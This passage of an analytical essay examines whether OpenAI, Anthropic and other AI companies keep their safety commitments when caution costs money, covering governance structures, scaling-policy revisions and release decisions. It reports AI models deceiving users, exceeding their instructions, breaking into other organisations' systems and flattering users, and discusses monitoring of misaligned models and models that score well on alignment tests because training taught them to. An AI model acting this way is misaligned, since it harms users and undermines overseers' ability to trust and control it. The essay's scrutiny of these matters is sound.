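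OpenAI won the case, but the ruling is no evidence that it kept to its mission, because the court didn't decide whether Musk's money had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken one, whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or whether anyone had profited unfairly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that jurors also didn't consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival.

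The deadline matters for other donors to such organisations, who may lose the right to sue while waiting to see whether the business will overwhelm the charity. OpenAI changed over many years, through a series of separate deals. If the three years ran back from August 2024, Musk should have known enough to sue by August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

### Anthropic's trust and its five kinds of shares

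Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board crisis. It is a "purpose trust", which trustees run to achieve a stated aim rather than to benefit particular people, as most trusts do. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the LTBT would elect one of five directors at first and three later. It can now elect four of seven.

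Anthropic divides money and votes among five classes of shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes most of the terms.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
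| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only "certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other partners; the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders control those seats. A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F vote. If they can't agree, it follows the split of the Class A votes, so public investors have a real say only when the founders are divided. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but have no general vote.

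Anthropic tells investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but it also warns that the founders' control could lead to decisions that hurt the share price, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Anthropic says it wanted the trust to give directors the accountability and incentives to balance profit against public benefit when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. The founders' control protects the company from impatient investors, while the trust is supposed to protect the mission from everyone with money at stake, including the founders.

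Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A trust that elects most of the board is much rarer.

### How a contested safety decision would work

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that Anthropic could be divided, for example, over whether a very advanced model is safe enough to release or needs a couple of months of extra tests.

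The structure would work well if public investors wanted the release and the founders wanted to wait. The investors could sell their shares, but neither they nor a hostile buyer could elect a director or pass a resolution without the founders' support.

If the founders want to release the model and the trustees want to wait, the trustees can't order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They can advise and try to persuade the four directors they elected. If all four agree, they can outvote the other three directors and delay the release.

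Those four directors don't have to follow the trustees' wishes, because PBC law requires them to use their own judgment on the company's behalf. If one of them thinks the model is safe, the board approves the release by four votes to three. The trust can then remove that director and elect another, but finding a replacement may take longer than releasing the model. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. If someone else can withhold that approval, the trust can be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors.

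A vacant board seat also weakens the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in October that one of the trust's seats had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break a tie. The trust therefore lacked a working majority for at least five months before the company sold its shares, even though it was entitled to choose most of the directors.

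If the trustees stopped the release, the founders could try to dissolve the trust. NPR reports that this requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, so a single founder who sided with the trustees could block it.

Tallarita warns that founders and employees could "ally" against the trust and neutralise its control, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the two groups together can overrule it. Anthropic writes on the prospectus cover that employees' Class E shares vote only on certain limited matters, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". That fits the idea that employees' consent is part of the process for overruling the trust. If an ordinary majority were enough and the founders' 50.1% counted towards it, the seven founders voting together could overrule the trust without the employees.

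The requirement for employees' consent would protect the trust only if enough employees disagreed with the founders. They might disagree, since many joined because they worried about AI, but blocking a release could also lower the value of their shares. Employees could also apply pressure without a formal vote, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when their threat to leave helped get Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive.

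### Who should be able to remove the guardians

The power to dissolve the trust is its main weakness as a safeguard for the mission, but Fried thinks such a power is why the structure might work. Gioino reports on a paper in which Fried and Idan Reiter compare the trust with the arrangement at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought that company in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission even against its own wishes, and it couldn't easily remove them.

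In 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's announced they would not renew the licence of the firm that sold their ice cream in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by American states followed. Unilever then gave the Israeli firm permanent rights to the brand, the opposite of what the directors wanted, and later spun off its whole ice cream business. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors failed in a similar way when they fired Altman, because he returned and they lost their seats.

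Gioino links the ice cream dispute to a fall of more than a fifth in Unilever's share price over six months, but part of that fall came from investors' dislike of Unilever's attempt to buy a large consumer health business around the end of that period. Three companies are also a very small sample from which to draw a rule. Still, in both completed cases, the guardians lost after abruptly using strong formal powers against people who controlled the money or the staff.

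Fried believes that guardians who can be dismissed will be more careful. He said in June that they could push a company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far". At the time, he understood that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. The terms that NPR described in November give every founder a veto, so outside investors can no longer end it alone. Trustees now have less reason to fear those investors and more reason to keep the founders' support. This is an improvement if the danger comes from shareholders, but a poor trade if the founders themselves misjudge a model because they are tired, competitive or overconfident.

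The trustees' independence also depends on who chooses them. Existing trustees elect new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. According to Zinner, they must first notify the board's nominating committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee under an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rules, as described in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Advance notice gives the founders a chance to object privately, but not a veto.

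Four of the five trustee seats were filled when Anthropic published its prospectus. The trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. The trustees can hire experts, and people from other fields may be less swayed by the industry's assumptions. But if experts disagreed about whether a model was safe, the trustees would have to decide whom to believe, and many of the best-informed experts work for Anthropic.

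For most of the trust's existence, outsiders couldn't check how much power it had. AI Lab Watch, a project that follows AI companies' safety practices, had objected that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust under unpublished terms. The trust agreement was still secret on 7 October 2026, when loops called for its release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also criticized the undisclosed terms two weeks later, days before the company published its prospectus. By then, Anthropic had been citing the trust for three years as a reason to believe the company would put its mission first.

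## Safety policies and release decisions when caution costs money

Anthropic's trustees can't order the company to delay a model, but they can ask whether it has followed its own rules. The main rules are in its frontier safety policy, a type of document that Anthropic introduced in September 2023 and most rivals have since adopted. These policies list dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the precautions each one requires. A company writes the rules before it knows what they will cost, and it can change them later.

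### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy divided models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter precautions at each higher level. PC Gamer quotes the policy's central promise, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety work falls behind.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception for what other developers did, and the company later broadened it. In 2023, the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with AI. In version 2.0 of the policy, released in 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own models would then add little to the danger. It promised to acknowledge publicly that it had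 lowered them and to press the US government for regulation.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the precautions the company plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and promises to stay in line with them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would also delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

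| Version | Date | Main change | Looser or stricter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safety work falls behind | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals' conduct; tests every six months instead of three | Looser |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause alone; new safety goals and risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
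| 3.2 | April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Includes a longer definition of automated AI research | Probably looser |

Anthropic made some of the smaller changes to its safety policy when a rule was becoming hard to meet. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in the same update it doubled the interval between rounds, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025 it narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may well have been, because hardly any company can stop a skilled and determined insider from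 stealing a file. But Anthropic changed the standard to one it could meet instead of delaying the model until it met the original.

The thresholds also changed. In February 2026, a model met the threshold for automated research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's July version requires progress to reach twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI. If capability had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold, which is two years' growth in one. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase. Alternatively, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The new wording is more precise, but a comparison with the fastest earlier period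 is probably harder to meet than one with an average.

The change to the weapons threshold is harder to classify because it requires a more capable model but covers less destructive weapons. Anthropic used to ask whether a model could significantly help a team build a weapon far worse than COVID-19. It now asks whether the model could stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would need, and it counts weapons comparable to COVID-19.

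### Anthropic's reasons, and the critics' reply

Anthropic says it dropped the promise because of the race between developers. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

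The argument is reasonable, but the company concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it removed the promise when keeping it required no sacrifice. Most developers think they are more careful than their rivals, and any that do could use the same argument.

Anthropic expects the new system to put pressure on the company in a different way. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, and grades its own progress against them. It says this is necessary because the work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", but the goals are "not hard commitments". In April it reported meeting two of them, one of which was to launch some ambitious security research projects. Launching a project is much easier than completing it, and Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects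 themselves.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy offered fixed capability levels, the precautions each level required to keep risk acceptable, and a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Many of them now expect it to make some effort on safety but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans". He also asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

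Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a living document and that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, a point it added in version 3.1. Withdrawing a promise openly is also better than keeping one that nobody intends to honour. But even though the company could revise the old promise, it was useful because an employee or journalist could point to a missing safeguard and ask why training had not stopped. The new policy allows Anthropic to continue training in the same circumstances.

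### OpenAI's clause about risky rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would do so only if it first confirmed that the danger had really changed, then announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

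The reasoning is that once a dangerous system is available, a second one with the same abilities adds little risk, since anyone who wants to misuse AI will use the one without safeguards. This argument works for a model about as capable as the rival's, but works badly for a better model, which could do things the rival's cannot. It also assumes that harm comes from people choosing the system with the weakest safeguards, so it doesn't cover a model that causes harm by itself.

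Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this clause and OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for whether its models could spread disinformation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI safety forum, makes the more basic complaint that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how certain it must be that its safeguards work. The four conditions share that weakness because OpenAI decides whether it has met them, except for the public announcement, which anyone can check.

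OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's new policy. OpenAI still has default requirements that apply to it alone, and it must explain any decision to lower them because of a rival. Anthropic was once in a similar position, but moved to unconditional plans and conditional recommendations in 16 months.

OpenAI and Anthropic also now have separate documents for legal compliance. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. OpenAI wrote a Frontier Governance Framework to comply and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic had done something similar earlier. This arrangement means a company can keep its most demanding promises in the document that carries no penalty. Nathan Calvin of Encode,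 a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects that Anthropic's legal version has no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

### Scoring the promises

Two projects have scored many companies by the same method, which avoids the problem of choosing examples selectively. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* looks at eight promises that developers made to the Biden administration, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and researching risks to society. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in 2024.

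*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned each commitment into a list of criteria and scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero on security means that a company has published no evidence that it protects its models. The company may still protect them, and there are good reasons not to tell thieves how. A company can also score well by publishing a thorough account of mediocre testing. The study therefore shows that outsiders couldn't verify about half of what companies had promised, but it provides much less evidence of how many promises they broke.

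The commitments were also easy to satisfy. For the first seven companies, those that mention particular models covered only systems more powerful than any then available, so a firm that stayed slightly behind the leaders had little to do. Another commitment was to use AI to help with society's greatest challenges, which these companies would want to do anyway.

The second project is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July 2026. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. It collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, partly from a survey of the companies, and a panel of independent experts then graded nine companies from A+ to F. The three best did as follows:

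| Area | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B− | B− |

eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic (just short of a B−), 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is 4.0. All three did best at sharing information and worst at planning for existential risk, an area the other six companies failed. Publishing a report takes some staff time, whereas a convincing plan to control superintelligence might require a company to stop building it. The pattern fits the idea that companies are most careful where caution costs them the least.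 But nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, so a company without commercial incentives might also get a D.

The rankings also changed quickly, with Meta rising from sixth to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh. Future of Life Institute reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first in the Index in the same year that it gave up its best-known promise. The grades compare companies with one another and rely on the experts' judgement, and eWEEK warns that they don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

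### When companies accepted a cost

A decision is more informative than a policy if the company had made a promise and keeping it was expensive. It also matters who made the decision and whether the company would have done the same for ordinary business reasons.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent example of a company giving up a finished product for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, so publicity was probably not the purpose.

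Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had a real but limited cost. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Customers already had a model only a few weeks old, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. If the cancelled model would have raised revenue by 5%, a month without it cost about $200 million at OpenAI's current rate of sales. That is less than 0.5% of annual revenue, though OpenAI was already missing its targets and preparing to raise money.

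A company might also have cancelled this model for commercial reasons. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a model when its faults would affect customers. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that works well for customers but endangers everyone else.

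In February 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, without the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Refusing put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million, a small part of Anthropic's revenue. The government also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would discourage military contractors from using Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused a day before the deadline, and the government carried out the threat. Anthropic's executives later told a court that the consequences could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

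Anthropic knew about the threat when it refused, so its refusal is better evidence than a sacrifice whose size became clear only afterwards. The refusal also won admiration, and Claude reached the top of Apple's list of free apps within days, but nobody could have counted on that beforehand. The limits were modest, however. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers list Anthropic among the companies that reversed earlier restrictions on military work between 2024 and 2026, so it was defending what remained of a position it had mostly given up.

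Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That was still far above the previous model's 33%. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so it can't add a filter or withdraw a model later, and removing data beforehand is one of the few precautions it can take. It had made no well-known promise to do so. It may also have wanted to avoid blame if criminals used its model. The removal probably lost it few sales, since most of its customers presumably don't need help with cyberattacks.

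Some other sacrifices are harder to check. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in the summer of 2026 that, to improve safety, they had slowed reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, welcomes attempts to have outsiders verify such claims but doubts there is yet much to verify. She argues that companies don't make structured claims about risk that evidence could clearly refute, and that a model may do well on an alignment test because it learned in training to do well on such tests. A reader who learns that a company slowed one stage of training doesn't know how long the stage would otherwise have taken or what the company did with the spare computing power.

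### When companies avoided a cost

The most often cited broken promise is the one OpenAI made to its superalignment team. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised to give it, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

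The promise was smaller than it sounded. Twenty percent of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would be 2% of its supply once that supply had grown tenfold. The four years also don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI could argue that safety work in other teams counts towards the 20%. It has never published figures that would show whether it is keeping the promise. ChatGPT's popularity had made chips scarce for every team, and Sutskever's vote to fire Altman can't have helped when the safety team asked for more. But a fixed share is supposed to protect a safety team when chips are scarce, because every chip it receives is one that a product can't use.

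OpenAI has reportedly cut the time it spends on safety testing. It tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. In May 2024, according to the *Washington Post*, it squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into a week. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, which people familiar with the process blamed on competition. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's revised framework, published the same month, relied on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews.

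OpenAI denied cutting corners, and shorter testing isn't always worse. Computers can run thousands of trials overnight that people once ran by hand, and a small update needs less testing than a new system. GPT-4 was also an unusual baseline for comparison because OpenAI had few rivals then and no comparable product to improve. The reports would be much more damaging if they showed that testers found a problem too late or asked for more time and didn't get it. On the available evidence, OpenAI accepted less time for finding problems, and nobody outside the company knows which problems it missed.

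At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to be open about how it assesses its most powerful models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its first safety document about the model until roughly three weeks later. Google described the early version as experimental, but it had offered that version to the public, so it got the commercial benefit of the release before it met the commitment.

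The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how a commercial measure can change a model. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and the new version flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged some users' delusions. OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited flattering users.

Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version preferred it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but the company had no specific test for flattery. It released the update on 25 April, began withdrawing it three days later, and admitted that overruling the testers had been "the wrong call".

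The staff who made this mistake believed their numbers, which measured what users liked, and that is close to what a consumer business wants. Commercial incentives can therefore contribute to such a mistake without anyone choosing profit over safety, which makes their influence hard to see from outside. OpenAI's quick reversal and detailed explanation count in its favour, but users were already publicly mocking the product, so withdrawing it was also in the company's commercial interest.

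Anthropic has had lapses too. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company left its biological weapons filters off for contractors who help train its models, for 11 months and across 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had promised in its policy to maintain such filters. It disclosed the gap itself in August 2026 and downgraded an assessment it had made in February. This seems more likely to have been an oversight than an attempt to save money. But Amodei counts the strength of these filters among the company's costly sacrifices, and they were off for a large group of people for most of a year.

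Anthropic has also released models with faults it knew about. After its models broke into other organisations' systems, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for similar faults. Neither company has published enough to show whether Anthropic's models were less deceptive than Astra or Anthropic set a lower standard for release.

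### Low risk because the models were limited

The most thorough outside check on any of these decisions came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a 186-page assessment of the danger its models posed. The *Risk Report* argues in one part that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and probably don't have severe hidden goals. It adds that if they did try something harmful, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

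In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

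Given this finding, Anthropic's past restraint reveals little about how it will behave once its models are strong enough to cause a catastrophe. A company whose models are too weak to cause one doesn't have to give up revenue to prevent it. In its policy, Anthropic allows the case for safety to "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first but says that other evidence will be necessary later. As its models improve, Anthropic will lose the most reliable of its three reasons for considering them safe, and delaying a release will cost it more revenue.

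METR's independence had limits. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers also worked only from the company's internal version of the report. METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, and that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

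Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company's reason was to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Withholding it could benefit safety by not accelerating the race, but it also protects a commercial advantage. Readers can't tell how much each motive mattered, and they have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the key evidence. The arrangement was still better than silence, since METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered.

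### People who left in 2026

Employees see more than auditors do, and several publicly criticized their companies when they left in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February, writing that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left the same week over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the *New York Times* that people had told the chatbot their most private thoughts. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the agreement OpenAI had made with the Pentagon after Anthropic refused. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September.

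Hitzig and Kalinowski each named a specific commercial decision and explained why they objected to it, so outsiders can assess their complaints without trusting them. In a much vaguer letter, Sharma mentioned pressure to set aside what matters most but gave no example. Coxon objected to building the technology at all, and even perfect management would not have resolved that objection.

People who leave usually give up unearned shares, so a resignation on principle is more convincing than a complaint from someone who stays. But it is hard to tell from resignations how common such concerns are. If one in twenty of Anthropic's 5,300 employees left in a year, nearly all of those 265 people would go without a public statement, some because they were content and others to protect a career or a friendship. Employees who think the company is doing well mostly stay and don't comment publicly. Departures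 can help identify problems to investigate, but counting them would reveal little about how often managers put money first.

### Why a list of cases cannot give a rate

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 exchange between Calvin and Amodei. Calvin listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic, including $500 billion in computing deals, the loss of the pause commitment, a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law, and a letter to Congress, which the company later retracted, attributing the models' break-ins to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Amodei replied with a list of costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety over the same year, including supporting SB 53, applying strict biological filters, delaying Mythos, clashing with the Pentagon and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei thinks his list far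 outweighs Calvin's.

Amodei also disputes that all nine items on Calvin's list belong there. He regards four, such as the computing deals and a team designing chips, as ordinary business, and accepts that Anthropic could have handled three others better. Mowshowitz agrees that the items on Amodei's list cost the company a great deal, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act as it did.

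Neither list could show how often Anthropic chooses caution, even if every item were correct. Suppose two companies each face 100 decisions in a year where being careful would cost money, and one takes the careful option 80 times and the other 20 times. For either company, a supporter could find nine good examples and a critic could find nine bad ones, so the lists would look alike even though one company chose caution four times as often. Calculating a rate would require knowing about all 100 decisions, and most of them never become public.

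Companies announce when caution costs them money, but the public learns of their safety shortcuts through leaks, former employees or visible failures. Shortcuts that harm nobody probably never become public.

| Decision | Earlier promise | Cost | Who decided | Another explanation | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal alignment standards | Accepted: about a month without a better model | OpenAI's management | A deceptive agent is a bad product | Press report, then confirmation |
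| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Limits on use | Accepted: a contract and a blacklisting | Amodei | Goodwill from staff and customers | Public dispute |
| Moonshot removes cyberattack data | None well known | Accepted: 9.5 points on one test | Moonshot | Less blame for misuse | Company announcement |
| OpenAI's superalignment team lacks chips | 20% of computing secured by July 2023 | Avoided: fewer chips for products | Managers who allocated chips | Shortage; conflict over Altman | Former staff and press |
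| OpenAI shortens testing | Tests before release | Avoided: weeks or months of delay | OpenAI's management | Faster, automated tests | Unnamed sources in the press |
| OpenAI releases flattering GPT-4o | Rule against flattery | Avoided: holding back an update users liked | OpenAI's management | Misleading test results | Users' complaints |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Earlier versions of its policy | Avoided: a possible future pause | The board, under the policy's rules | Pausing alone may not help | Company announcement |
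| Anthropic leaves biological filters off | Filters at least as strong as its first ones | Unclear | Perhaps nobody | Oversight | Company's risk report |

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published the policy without the promise to pause. Two days later, under the same leadership, it refused the Pentagon's terms. People who judged the company by only one of these decisions would have reached firm but opposite conclusions, depending on which one they chose.

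A fair estimate would start with a set of decisions chosen before anyone knew their outcomes, such as all frontier model releases by five companies over two years. For each release, researchers would record which tests the company had promised, whether it finished them beforehand, how many days the testers had, and whether it changed the release date after a rival's launch or a weak sales forecast. The White House study and the *AI Safety Index* come closest, but they mostly score what companies publish. The companies, or inspectors with the same access as employees, would have to provide the dates of internal tests and forecasts.

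Even a well-measured rate would give every decision equal weight. A company that was careful about 99 releases and careless about the one model capable of taking over its own training would score 99%. Companies have had plenty of practice with ordinary releases, where a delay costs some sales and a mistake harms some users. But on METR's reading of Anthropic's models, the company had not yet faced a release decision about a model with that capability, at least up to July 2026.
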